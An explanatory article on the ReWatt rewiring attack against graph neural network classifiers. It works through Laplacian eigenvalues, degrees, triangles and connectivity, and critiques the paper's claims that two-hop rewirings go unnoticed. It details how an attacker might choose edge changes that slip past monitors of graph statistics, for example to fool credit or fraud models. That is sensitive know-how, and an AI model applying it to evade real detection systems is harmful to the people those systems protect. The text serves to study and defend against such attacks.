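# Rewiring attacks on graph neural networks under a limited budget of edge changes

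## What does it mean to attack a graph neural network through its edges?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the links between pairs of them (edges). A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a social network or a record of payments between accounts. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default choice for data with relational structure and surveys their use in twelve fields, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

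An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that causes the model to give a wrong answer. An attacker targeting an image classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. In a graph, an edge either exists or does not, so the attacker has to choose a few edges to add or delete. One way to do this is rewiring, which deletes one edge of a node and connects that node to another node two steps away. *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces ReWatt, an attack that uses these rewirings.

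*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why someone might attack a graph's edges. A credit model may learn that people with many high-credit contacts tend to have high credit themselves. A criminal could then raise their score by connecting with high-credit people on Facebook or LinkedIn, which costs almost nothing and doesn't change the criminal's own finances.

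### A graph of five people

Suppose Ana opens an online discussion. Ben, Carla and Dev each reply to Ana, and Eli replies to Dev. We can represent the discussion as a graph in which each user is a node and an edge connects two users if one has replied to the other. Ana then has edges to Ben, Carla and Dev, and Dev also has an edge to Eli.

The adjacency matrix A stores the same drawing as a table, with a 1 wherever two people share an edge:

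| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A node's degree is the number of edges it has. Ana has degree 3, Dev has degree 2, and everyone else has degree 1. The degree matrix D has these degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The hop distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on a path between them, so Eli is two hops from Ana and three from Ben. Two-hop neighbours, such as Eli and Ana, share a neighbour but have no edge between them. Each node may also have features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the age of an account. Each node's features form one row of the matrix X.

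### From the graph to a label

The model that Ma and colleagues attack is a graph convolutional network, or GCN, a widely used kind of GNN. It holds one vector per node and updates all of them at once, layer by layer. One layer computes

F' = ReLU(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) F W)

where F has one row per node and starts out equal to X. Multiplying by A replaces each node's row with the sum of its neighbours' rows. The two factors D^(−1/2) scale that sum, so that what node u contributes to node v gets the weight 1/√(d_u·d_v), with d for degree. W is a matrix of weights that the model learns in training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros.

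For example, suppose all five people have the single feature 1 and W is 1. Eli has one neighbour, Dev, and ends up with 1/√2, about 0.71. Ben and Carla get 0.58 each, Dev 1.12 and Ana 1.56. Deleting the edge between Dev and Eli reduces Eli's value to zero. It also raises Ana's value from 1.56 to 1.73, even though Ana's own edges are unchanged, because Dev's degree falls from 2 to 1 and Dev's contribution to Ana is therefore weighted more heavily.

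The usual GCN layer, which Bahi derives, first adds an edge from every node to itself so that the node's own vector is included in its update. Ma and colleagues omit these self-loops from their formula. Either way, each additional layer carries information one hop further, and their classifier has three layers.

After the last layer, the model has one vector per node, and pooling combines these into the single vector needed to label the whole discussion. Ma and colleagues use max pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate over all nodes (1.56 in the example, 1.73 after the edge is removed). Summing or averaging the node vectors would also work. Bahi explains that pooling must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. A small ordinary neural network then turns the pooled vector into a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the prediction.

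Pooling is only necessary in graph classification, where a model trains on many separate labeled graphs and then labels graphs that were not in its training data, for instance sorting molecules by their function. In node classification, the data are typically one large graph with labels on some nodes, and the model predicts the rest, such as the subject of each paper in a citation database. An attacker of a node classifier wants to change the label of a chosen node and can work on the edges around it, whereas an attacker of a graph classifier has to shift the pooled vector of the entire graph. Ma and colleagues point out that most attacks before ReWatt were built for node classification, so much of the surrounding literature applies to rewiring attacks on whole graphs only by analogy.

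### When the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph given to a model that has already been trained on clean data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data. ReWatt is an evasion attack because the classifier is trained and fixed before the attacker begins.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing matters for node classification in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They altered a graph and tested the existing model on it (evasion), then retrained the model on the altered graph and tested it again (poisoning). On the citation graph Cora, with one change allowed per target node, the Nettack attack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of its targets under evasion and 33.5% under poisoning. All seven attacks in that comparison did better under poisoning, each by less than five percentage points.

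Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the model. Dai and colleagues rank four levels of access, from most to least. At the first, white-box access, the attacker can obtain any information about the model, including gradients, which give the direction and rate at which its output would change with each entry of the input. At the second, the attacker submits graphs and receives predictions with confidence scores, so the attacker can see a change's effect on the score even when the label stays the same. At the third, the attacker receives only the label. At the fourth, the attacker can query the model on some graphs but must attack others without querying the model on them.

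In ReWatt, the attacker submits a graph, original or modified, and sees only its predicted label. This is commonly called a black-box attack, though usage varies. Ngo and colleagues classify an attacker who trains a substitute model and computes gradients on it as gray-box, and they assume that this attacker has the victim's training data. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) instead classifies attacks with substitute models as black-box. So when two papers both report black-box results, it is worth checking what information the attacker could request in each.

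### The attacker's problem

Changing a prediction is easy if anything goes. Replace a discussion about films with one about religion and the label will probably change, as it should. The attack is only interesting if the right answer has stayed the same, and Dai and colleagues build this into their definition. For a classifier f and a graph G with true label y, the attacker looks for a modified graph G̃ such that

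f(G̃) ≠ y, subject to I(G, G̃) = 1

where I equals 1 when the two graphs are equivalent for the purposes of the task. If some gold-standard classifier exists, it can decide which graphs are equivalent. Usually none does, and then Dai and colleagues fall back on closeness. The number of edges added and deleted has to stay within a limit, and every edge of G̃ has to join nodes that were at most b hops apart in G. The attacker thus searches a set of allowed graphs around the original. Whether every graph in the set really deserves the original label is an assumption, and a rule about counts and distances cannot establish it.

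Ma and colleagues define the set differently, as the graphs that an attacker can reach with a limited budget of rewirings. They also use a different goal, f(T(G)) ≠ f(G), where T(G) is the attacked graph. This compares the new prediction with the old one and ignores the true label, so an attack that corrects a wrong prediction counts as a success. The goal is reasonable for testing how stable the predictions are, but it is a poorer measure of damage.

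An attacker can change three parts of the input. An edge attack adds or deletes links among the existing nodes. A feature attack changes the numbers attached to those nodes. An injection attack adds new nodes that the attacker controls and links them to the existing ones. Overviews tend to mention only two of these. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field into feature and structure attacks, and *JANUS* (2025) divides it into structure perturbation and node injection.

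### The Laplacian as a yardstick

Restricting an attack to graphs "close" to the original requires a measure of closeness. The obvious measure is the number of changed edges, but it treats all edges alike even though some matter more than others. In the five-person thread, deleting the Dev–Eli edge cuts Eli off from everybody, while in a dense group of friends losing one link hardly matters.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that reflects this difference. It is defined as L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and A is the adjacency matrix. If x assigns a number to each node, then xᵀLx is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends. The sum is small when linked nodes have similar numbers. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero x satisfies Lx = λx, so multiplying x by L only rescales it. A graph with n nodes has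 n eigenvalues, counting repeats, and none is negative. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph.

The second-smallest eigenvalue of L is the algebraic connectivity. It equals the lowest value xᵀLx can take when the numbers in x average zero and their squares add up to one. This value is low if the graph splits into two groups with few links between them, because x can be roughly constant within each group, so only the links between the groups add much to xᵀLx. If the graph is already disconnected, the value is zero.

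The eigenvalues for Ana's thread are 0, 0.52, 1, 2.31 and 4.17, so the algebraic connectivity is 0.52. Deleting the edge between Dev and Eli lowers it to zero. Adding an edge between Ben and Eli instead creates a ring of four people and raises it to 0.83.

Ma and colleagues use the eigenvalues to argue that rewiring is less noticeable than simply adding or deleting edges. Their argument applies only to that test. A moderator reading the thread might still spot an odd reply that barely changes the eigenvalues.

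### Who could change which edges?

Threads like Ana's are a standard test case. REDDIT-MULTI-12K, the larger of the two Reddit collections that Ma and colleagues attack, has 11,929 graphs with 391 nodes and 457 edges on average. *Persistence Bag-of-Words for Topological Data Analysis* (2018) explains that each node is a user, that an edge means one user commented on the other's posting, and that the task is to predict the thread's subreddit, or topic forum, such as "worldnews", "videos" or "atheism". Stanford SNAP's *Reddit Threads* is a similar set of 203,088 threads, where the task is to tell discussions from non-discussions.

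The Stanford threads come without node features, so anyone training a GNN on them has to supply some. If those features are the node degrees, changing an edge also changes the features. Ma and colleagues' formulation holds the feature matrix X fixed while the adjacency matrix A changes, which separates the two effects in theory.

The edges in such data may also carry little useful information. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, trained standard GNNs on graph collections with the real edges and again with randomised ones. On both Reddit collections they tested, the models did significantly better with random edges. A classifier of this kind may well react to a moved edge, but it is hard to be confident that the original edges gave it much information about the topic.

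An ordinary participant can rewire some edges without special rights. Eli wrote the only comment that links Eli to Dev, so Eli can delete it and reply to Ana instead, which is a complete rewiring. Ana can add an edge to Eli by replying, but cannot remove any existing edge because other people wrote the comments that Ana's edges depend on. Within the thread, only Ben and Carla can create an edge between Ben and Carla. A moderator can remove edges by removing other people's comments, but can post only under the moderator's own name. Only someone who can write to the stored data, or who runs many of the accounts, can change edges freely.

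ReWatt assumes nearly that full freedom, since it may pick any edge in the graph. A thread of 391 users contains about 76,000 pairs of users, and a single participant belongs to only 390 of them. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* argues that changing existing edges or features requires permission over them, which limits such attacks in practice. This objection favors the paper's own method, an injection attack, but Ana's position supports it. ReWatt also needs a new label after every rewiring. On a live site, the attacker would have to edit the public thread each time, unless they could run the classifier on a private copy.

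## What does one rewiring change in a graph, and what does it keep?

A rewiring (f, s, t) deletes the edge between nodes f and s and adds an edge between f and t. Ma and colleagues call these nodes v_fir, v_sec and v_thi. They require s to be a neighbour of f, and t to be a two-hop neighbour of f, meaning that t shares a neighbour with f but has no edge to f yet. Nodes s and t may or may not be neighbours of each other.

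The order of the first two nodes matters. On the edge between Dev and Eli in Ana's thread, if f is Eli, then t must be Ana, who is Eli's only two-hop neighbour. If f is Dev, then t can be Ben or Carla. The graph's four edges, each taken in both directions, allow 12 rewirings in total.

Graph theorists named such operations before anyone used them in attacks. *Induced Subgraphs of Johnson Graphs* (2010) lists edge moves, rotations, jumps and slides, and defines an edge move as removing one edge and adding another anywhere among the same nodes. ReWatt's operation is a narrower kind of edge move, because both edges must end at f and the new one must connect f to a node two hops away. An edge slide is narrower still, because t must also be a neighbour of s. One end of the edge then moves from s to t along the edge between them, as in Eli's move from Dev to Ana.

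### What every rewiring keeps

A rewiring keeps all the nodes and the number of edges, and therefore the total degree, which is twice the number of edges. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage over adding or deleting edges. Node f also keeps its own degree, since it loses one neighbour and gains another.

Rewiring does not change the sum of the eigenvalues of the Laplacian L. For any square matrix, the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, and the diagonal entries of L are the node degrees. In Ana's thread the eigenvalues add up to 8, twice the number of edges, both before and after any of the 12 rewirings. Adding an edge would raise the sum by 2, and deleting one would lower it by 2. Individual eigenvalues can still change a lot under rewiring, but if one goes up, at least one other has to come down.

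These constraints are weak. *An algorithm to prescribe the configuration of a finite graph* (2010) proves that slides can turn any connected graph into any other connected graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges. Every slide is a valid rewiring, so only the budget prevents an attacker from replacing a thread's whole structure while keeping it connected throughout and preserving its numbers of users and edges.

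### Degrees: one node loses a neighbour, another gains one

The degree of f stays the same, while s loses one neighbour and t gains one. When Eli moves the reply from Dev to Ana, Dev's degree falls from 2 to 1 and Ana's rises from 3 to 4. The thread's degrees, sorted from largest to smallest, change from 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 to 4, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) incorrectly state in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* that ReWatt's operation preserves "the degrees of the nodes", and their summary table lists it as degree-preserving. Ma and colleagues claim only that the total degree stays the same. The difference matters to a defender because monitoring each user's number of contacts would reveal two changes per rewiring.

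The sorted list of degrees stays the same only when s starts with exactly one more neighbour than t, because the two nodes then swap degrees. For example, Ben can delete the reply to Ana and reply to Dev instead. Ana's degree falls from 3 to 2 and Dev's rises from 2 to 3. The new thread has the same shape as the old one, with Dev now at the centre and Ana in Dev's former position. If all five people have the same features, a GCN followed by pooling produces the same output for both threads, so an attacker who chose this rewiring would waste it.

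A GCN layer scales the contribution one node makes to another by the degrees of both nodes. A rewiring that changes the degree of s or t therefore also changes the weights on all of that node's remaining edges.

An attacker who wants to keep every node's degree unchanged needs a different operation, the double edge swap. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, start with two edges, u–v and u′–v′, with no edge joining one pair to the other. They delete both and add u–u′ and v–v′, so each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains one. Kenlay and colleagues note that this differs slightly from Ma and colleagues' rewiring. A swap takes four edge flips, while a rewiring takes two. Because all degrees stay fixed, so do the weights on the untouched edges, which helps Kenlay and colleagues bound the change in a model's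 output.

Some newer attacks come with a weaker guarantee about degrees. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attacks node classifiers on graphs with several types of nodes and edges, such as a bibliographic database. Each rewiring deletes one edge at the target node and adds another of the same type there. The target therefore keeps its total degree, as f does in ReWatt, and its degree for each type of edge. The nodes at the other ends of the two edges do not keep their degrees, and Gao and colleagues claim preservation only for the target.

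### When does a rewiring cut the graph in two?

Ma and colleagues argue that a rewiring is less likely than a deletion to disconnect a graph, because it also adds an edge. The rewiring (f, s, t) disconnects a connected graph exactly when the edge f–s is the only link between two parts of the graph and t is not a neighbour of s.

To see why, suppose first that f–s is not the only link between two parts of the graph. Then another route connects f to s, and deleting the edge disconnects nothing. Now suppose that it is the only link. Deleting it separates the part containing f from the part containing s, and the new edge f–t reconnects them only if t lies in the part with s. If t lies there, it must be a neighbour of s, because t was two hops from f before the rewiring and any path from f into that part had to start with f–s. Conversely, if t is a neighbour of s, the edge s–t survives the rewiring,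 so t lies in the same part as s.

Every edge in Ana's thread is the only link between two parts of the thread. Of the 12 possible rewirings, eight are slides, where t is a neighbour of s, and these keep the thread connected. The other four cut somebody off. For instance, if Dev is f, Eli is s and Ben is t, Dev ends up linked to Ben and nobody is linked to Eli.

Large discussion threads resemble this example more than a dense group of friends does. The average thread in REDDIT-MULTI-12K has 391 nodes and 457 edges, and a connected graph of that size needs at least 390 edges. Many of the thread's edges are probably sole links, including the edge of every user who has only one neighbour.

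Once a rewiring splits the graph, later rewirings may split off more pieces but can never rejoin them, because each new edge connects f to a node t that f can already reach in the current graph. If a graph is disconnected at the start, its algebraic connectivity therefore stays at zero throughout the attack and can't be used to tell a subtle rewiring from a drastic one.

*Quasi-isometries, contractions, and intersection graphs* (2026) shows that a slide changes the distance between any two nodes by at most a factor of two. A path that used the old edge f–s can go through t instead, which adds one step. A path that uses the new edge f–t could have gone through s before the slide. This bound is not guaranteed for rewirings in which s and t are not neighbours, and a cut leaves some pairs of nodes with no path between them.

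### Triangles

A triangle is a set of three nodes with an edge between each pair, and the number of triangles is a common indicator of how tightly knit a network is. Deleting f–s destroys one triangle for every common neighbour of f and s. Adding f–t creates one for every common neighbour of f and t other than s. Node s does not count because its edge to f has gone. The net change is therefore

(common neighbours of f and t, leaving out s) − (common neighbours of f and s)

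Since t is two hops from f, they have at least one common neighbour. The rewiring creates at least one triangle unless s is their only common neighbour. Moving the edge to a node three or more hops from f could never create a triangle, because f and that node would have no common neighbour.

Ana's thread starts with no triangles. The eight slides create none, but each of the four rewirings that cut somebody off creates exactly one. For example, when Dev drops Eli for Ben, Dev, Ana and Ben form a triangle. A moderator who counted triangles would notice those four rewirings and miss the eight slides.

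### How far do the eigenvalues move?

The effect of a rewiring on the Laplacian L can be measured with xᵀLx, which sums the squared difference between the values of x at the two ends of every edge. Rewiring replaces edge f–s with f–t, so for fixed x it changes xᵀLx by exactly (x[f] − x[t])² − (x[f] − x[s])².

If x is an eigenvector of L with length 1, then xᵀLx equals its eigenvalue λ. Treating x as if it were still an eigenvector after the rewiring gives the estimate

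Δλ ≈ (x[f] − x[t])² − (x[f] − x[s])²

The eigenvalue should rise if x differs more across the new edge than across the old one, and fall if it differs less. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the ReWatt paper, gives the same expression in factored form, (2x[f] − x[t] − x[s])(x[s] − x[t]). The estimate is therefore zero when s and t have the same value or when the value at f is exactly halfway between theirs.

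Both versions of the ReWatt paper state the formula with an equals sign, but it is only a first-order estimate, because the eigenvector changes along with the graph. *Efficient Transport Networks through Edge Pruning by Relative Resistance* (2026) derives the exact change in algebraic connectivity from weakening or removing an edge. It has one term that corresponds to the estimate above and a second term, which the estimate omits, that depends on how far the eigenvector has shifted.

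The omission is harmless when the change to the graph is tiny. Noschese and Reichel (2025), in *Sensitivity of Perron and Fiedler eigenpairs to structural perturbations of a network*, derive the estimate for a slight decrease in an edge's weight and assume that the eigenvalue occurs only once. Neither assumption is safe in an unweighted graph, because removing an edge takes it from present to absent in one step, and repeated eigenvalues are common in symmetric graphs.

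Ben's move from Ana to Dev shows how badly the estimate can fail. The new thread has the same shape as the old one, so every eigenvalue stays the same. Yet the formula predicts that the algebraic connectivity will rise by 0.53, more than doubling from 0.52.

For algebraic connectivity, at least, the estimated change is never too low, because this eigenvalue is a minimum of xᵀLx. The old eigenvector is still one of the candidates after a rewiring, and it yields the old value plus the estimated change, so the true minimum cannot be higher than that. *Single-Chord Augmentation of Weighted Cycles for Algebraic Connectivity and Network Coherence* (Deng, Chang and Yang, 2026) uses this bound for added edges, and *Deep Community Detection* (2014) uses it for removed ones. A negative estimate therefore guarantees that the algebraic connectivity falls, but the connectivity may not rise when the estimate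 is positive.

### Two triangles joined by one edge

A six-node graph is enough to test whether a rewiring disturbs a graph less than an addition or a deletion does. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and the edge 3–4 joins them. Because that edge is a bottleneck, the algebraic connectivity is low, at 0.438.

The eigenvector for this value separates the two triangles. Nodes 1 and 2 have the value 0.465, node 3 has 0.261, node 4 has −0.261, and nodes 5 and 6 have −0.465. Now apply the rewiring (1, 2, 4), which deletes 1–2 and adds 1–4. It is valid because node 4 is two hops from node 1, by way of node 3. The estimated change is

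(0.465 + 0.261)² − (0.465 − 0.465)² = 0.527

which would bring the algebraic connectivity to 0.965. Computing the eigenvalues of the new graph directly gives 0.631. The table compares this with some other changes to the same graph.

| Change to the original graph | Edges | Triangles | Algebraic connectivity | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 0.438 | – |
| Delete 1–2 | 6 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
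| Rewire (1, 2, 4) | 7 | 2 | 0.631 | 0.965 |
| Delete 1–2, add 1–5 (three hops) | 7 | 1 | 0.722 | 1.302 |
| Add 1–4 | 8 | 3 | 0.764 | 0.965 |
| Swap 1–2 and 5–6 for 1–5 and 2–6 | 7 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.166 |

The estimates are far too high because the eigenvector changes with the graph. Once node 1 has edges to both 3 and 4, its value drops from 0.465 to 0.073, between the values of its two neighbours. The squared difference across the new edge is therefore 0.056, not the 0.527 used in the formula. The estimate of 1.302 for the three-hop move is impossible because, after the deletion of 1–2, the next eigenvalue above the algebraic connectivity is 1, and Deng and colleagues show that adding a single edge can never raise the algebraic connectivity past that eigenvalue.

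The figures partly support Ma and colleagues. The two-hop rewiring raises the algebraic connectivity by 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the three-hop move and 0.33 for adding the edge 1–4 alone. The deletion partly offsets the addition, as expected, because removing an edge never raises algebraic connectivity, as Noschese and Reichel show. *Modeling the Evolution of Networks as Shrinking Structural Diversity* (2020) explains why adding an edge to a connected graph never lowers it.

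The rewiring still increases the algebraic connectivity by 44%. Ma and colleagues expect two-hop neighbours to have similar values in the eigenvectors that matter here, but nodes 1 and 4 do not, because the short path between them crosses the bottleneck. Two hops can be enough to go from one community to another, since all the friends of someone with a contact in another group are within two steps of that group.

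Deleting edge 1–2 without adding another does not change the algebraic connectivity, because nodes 1 and 2 have the same value in the eigenvector and the edge between them contributes nothing to xᵀLx. By this measure, the deletion is less noticeable than the rewiring (1, 2, 4). A monitor could still detect the deletion because the number of edges falls from 7 to 6, one triangle disappears, and the third-smallest eigenvalue drops from 3 to 1. The rewiring lowers that eigenvalue a little less, to 1.47.

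The order can reverse under a different measure. The preprint of the ReWatt paper also mentions effective graph resistance, which is the sum of the resistances between all pairs of nodes when every edge is a one-ohm resistor. The original graph has a total of 21 ohms. The rewiring lowers this to 18.3 and the deletion raises it to 25, so the rewiring is the smaller change by this measure. The preprint's formula for effective graph resistance contains a mistake. It multiplies the number of nodes by the sum of the non-zero eigenvalues, but the correct formula, given by Deng and colleagues, uses the sum of their reciprocals. The preprint's version would give the same value before and after any rewiring that keeps a connected graph connected, because rewiring doesn't change the sum of the eigenvalues.

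The double edge swap in the last row of the table leaves every node's degree unchanged, which no rewiring can do, but it destroys both triangles and more than doubles the algebraic connectivity. A defender who checks only degrees would miss the swap, even though it is the most conspicuous change in the table to anyone who checks the Laplacian.

The two-hop condition also applies to each step separately, and Ma and colleagues recompute the valid choices after every rewiring. An attacker can therefore join node 1 to node 5 in two rewirings. The rewiring (1, 2, 4) brings node 5 within two hops of node 1, and the rewiring (1, 4, 5) then moves the edge to node 5. The final graph is the same as after the forbidden three-hop move, but reaching it uses one more rewiring from the budget.

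## Why must the new edge join nodes two hops apart?

Dai and colleagues justify keeping a new edge short by appealing to how people make friends, while Ma and colleagues appeal to the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. The first reason assumes an observer who looks at who knows whom, and the second assumes a monitor that computes eigenvalues, so one may detect a rewiring that the other misses.

### Friends of friends

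Dai and colleagues proposed a hop limit in 2018, a year before the ReWatt preprint. They describe two kinds of suspicious behaviour in a friendship network. One is adding or deleting many friends in a short period, which they rule out by capping the number of changed edges. The other is befriending someone with whom one shares no friends, which they rule out by allowing new edges only between nodes at most b hops apart. With b = 2, new friends must already have a friend in common. They add that a classifier can easily enforce the hop limit by ignoring any change that breaks it.

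ReWatt's distance limit is looser because Ma and colleagues measure distance again after every rewiring, while Dai and colleagues always measure it in the original graph. In the graph of two triangles, ReWatt can add the edge between nodes 1 and 5 in two rewirings, but Dai and colleagues' rule with b = 2 would forbid it.

The 2018 experiments did not test the limit on new edges. For graph classification, Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a GNN to count each graph's components (its separate pieces). A simple program can compute the right answer, so they required only that an attack leave that answer unchanged, and they set no hop limit. Of the three successful attacks they illustrate, two join nodes four hops apart and one joins nodes two hops apart.

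Distance has no bearing on the true label in that task. An edge added inside a component never changes the number of components, however far apart its ends are, but a two-hop rewiring can split a component and so change the right answer. In the node classification experiments, Dai and colleagues did require small changes, but the attacker could only delete a single edge within two hops of the target, so the limit on new edges didn't apply.

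The friendship argument also weakens when a rewiring deletes the edge that made f and t friends of friends. Dev is the only contact that Eli and Ana share, so moving Eli's reply from Dev to Ana leaves an edge between two people with no contact in common, which is the pattern that Dai and colleagues consider suspicious. The same is true of all eight slides in Ana's thread. A defender would need an earlier copy of the thread to know that the two people used to be two hops apart.

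On Reddit, an edge between strangers is not suspicious, because people reply to strangers all the time. Ma and colleagues report a global clustering coefficient of 0.0087 for REDDIT-MULTI-12K, which means that, averaged over the threads, only 0.87% of two-step paths have ends that are also joined by an edge. Users who share a contact are therefore rarely linked directly.

The average thread also has only about 70 more edges than it needs to keep each component connected. Each surplus edge can account for at most three edges in triangles, so fewer than half of the thread's 457 edges lie in triangles. Most genuine replies therefore connect users who have no contact in common, so a rule modelled on friendship is a poor guide to which replies would look odd.

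### Smooth eigenvectors

Ma and colleagues base their own argument on the small eigenvalues. If λ is small, linked nodes must have similar values in its eigenvector x, which they call smooth. They therefore expect a node two hops from f to have a value closer to f's than a more distant node has. In the first-order estimate, the squared difference between the values at the new edge's ends raises λ, so a short edge should raise it less than a long one.

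The argument can be made exact. Suppose a path of k edges connects f to t. The squared difference between its ends is at most k times the sum of the squared differences along it (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and that sum is at most λ. Therefore

(x[f] − x[t])² ≤ kλ

The estimated rise is at most 2λ for a two-hop edge and 3λ for a three-hop edge. Since the estimate is never below the true rise in algebraic connectivity, one two-hop rewiring can at most triple that eigenvalue in a connected graph, and a three-hop rewiring can at most quadruple it. This guarantee is loose and weakens slowly with distance, with no sharp change between two hops and three.

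The two-hop bound is useful only when the eigenvalue λ is below 1. The squares of the entries of x add up to 1, so (x[f] − x[t])² is at most 2 for any two nodes, and when λ is 1 or more, the two-hop bound is no lower than that. Ma and colleagues do restrict their claim to the first few eigenvalues.

The argument compares short new edges with long ones, but not rewiring with deletion. The two ends of a deleted edge are one hop apart, so by the same reasoning a deletion should move a small eigenvalue by at most λ, half the bound for a two-hop rewiring. If smoothness is what makes a change hard to notice, an attacker should prefer deleting edges to moving them.

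*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a later review, overstates the result by calling it "proved" that rewiring affects algebraic connectivity and effective graph resistance less than adding or deleting edges does. The two-triangle graph is a counterexample, since deleting edge 1–2 changes its algebraic connectivity less than the rewiring (1, 2, 4) does. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that Ma co-wrote, says more cautiously that rewiring tends to preserve the eigenvalues, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define an unnoticeable change to a graph.

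### Measurements on Reddit threads

Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of rewiring on real graphs. They took the REDDIT-MULTI-12K threads that ReWatt had attacked successfully and made as many edge additions and deletions to each original thread as ReWatt had made rewirings. They then counted the components.

| | Original threads | After ReWatt | After adding and deleting edges |
|---|---|---|---|
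| Average number of components | 2.6 | 3.02 | 5.2 |
| Threads that gained components | – | 20% | 87% |

They sorted each thread's eigenvalues from smallest to largest and averaged the relative change at each position, |λ before − λ after| / λ before, over the threads. At most positions, adding and deleting edges changed the eigenvalue much more than ReWatt did.

The averages come from a small sample of at most 90 threads. The test set was 2% of the collection, or about 240 threads, and ReWatt changed the label of roughly a third of them at its largest budget. A rewiring can never rejoin separate pieces, so the whole increase in the average from 2.6 to 3.02 pieces comes from the 20% of threads that broke up further, which gained about two pieces each.

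Still, rewiring looks better than deletion on component counts. ReWatt deletes an edge at every step, and many edges in these threads are the only link between two parts, yet four in five threads gained no components. Either ReWatt mostly chose edges that were not the only link, or the new edge usually reconnected the parts that the deletion had separated.

The comparison with adding edges is much less convincing, because Ma and colleagues do not explain how they chose which edges to add and delete. Adding an edge cannot disconnect a graph, and deleting one creates at most one new component, and only if that edge was the sole link between two parts of the graph. The rise from an average of 2.6 components per thread to 5.2 therefore required an average of at least 2.6 such deletions per thread. Flipping random pairs of users would not have produced this result, because so few pairs have an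 edge that nearly every flip would have added one.

The comparison must therefore have included many deliberate deletions, and their proportion determines the result. If Ma and colleagues had only added edges, no thread would have gained a component, whereas 20% did with ReWatt. The 87% figure is also unlikely to describe RL-S2V, the attack by Dai and colleagues that is ReWatt's main rival. RL-S2V learns which edges to add or delete, and Ma and colleagues observe that its design biases it towards adding edges in sparse graphs.

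It is also unclear whether the comparison edits fooled the classifier. ReWatt's edits all did, because Ma and colleagues chose only threads where they succeeded. If the added and deleted edges left most labels unchanged, the study compares successful attacks with mostly unsuccessful ones. A fairer test would compare how much each kind of edit disturbs the thread, using only edits that change the label.

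The relative change is also undefined for some eigenvalues, because its formula divides by the original eigenvalue and a thread with several components has several eigenvalues equal to zero. The preprint by Ma and colleagues states that the work considers only connected graphs, but its appendix gives the average of 2.6 components. Neither version explains how the zeros were handled. Eigenvalues slightly above zero can also distort an average, because a tiny absolute change in one of them is a huge relative change, and a few threads with such eigenvalues can dominate the result.

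The eigenvalue results also depend on the component counts, because each deletion that splits a component adds a zero to the list of eigenvalues. A set of edits that breaks up 87% of the threads will therefore score badly on both measures for the same reason.

Neither measurement isolates the effect of the two-hop limit. Ma and colleagues also trained a version of ReWatt that could attach the new edge to any node, but they report only how often it succeeded and comment that it "may lead to" more noticeable changes. Comparing its effect on components and eigenvalues with that of the standard version would have shown directly what the limit achieves. The limit could even be a disadvantage for preserving components, because an unrestricted attacker can reconnect pieces that an earlier step separated, and the two-hop rule prevents this.

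### Threads with a hub

How much the two-hop limit restricts an attacker depends on the shape of the graph. Suppose 390 people reply only to one poster. Each replier is then two hops from every other replier, through the poster. An attacker can move a replier's edge from the poster to any of the other 389, so the limit excludes nobody. If the 391 people instead formed a chain, each replying to the one before, only about 1% of all pairs would be within two hops of each other.

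The spectral argument also works poorly for the hub thread. The thread's algebraic connectivity is exactly 1, however many repliers it has. Moving one replier's edge from the poster to another replier lowers it to about 0.38, while adding an edge between the same two repliers without deleting one leaves it at 1. By this measure, only the two-hop rewiring is noticeable, the reverse of what Ma and colleagues claim for rewiring in general.

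Smoothness gives no protection here because the eigenvalue is too large. One eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is 0.71 at one replier, −0.71 at another and 0 everywhere else. These two repliers are only two hops apart, yet their values differ by as much as any two entries in a vector of length 1 can.

Many real threads are close to stars. *GNNExplainer* (2019) finds that question-and-answer threads in the REDDIT-BINARY collection have two or three users linked to many users with few other contacts. According to *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022), graphs in that collection typically have one or two nodes of high degree, although some users sit at the end of long comment chains. One reason, according to *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (2018), is that Reddit shows people the post before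 the comments, so the post attracts more direct replies than a typical comment does. The nodes in that paper's graphs are posts and comments rather than users, but a post that draws many replies also makes its writer a hub in the graph of users.

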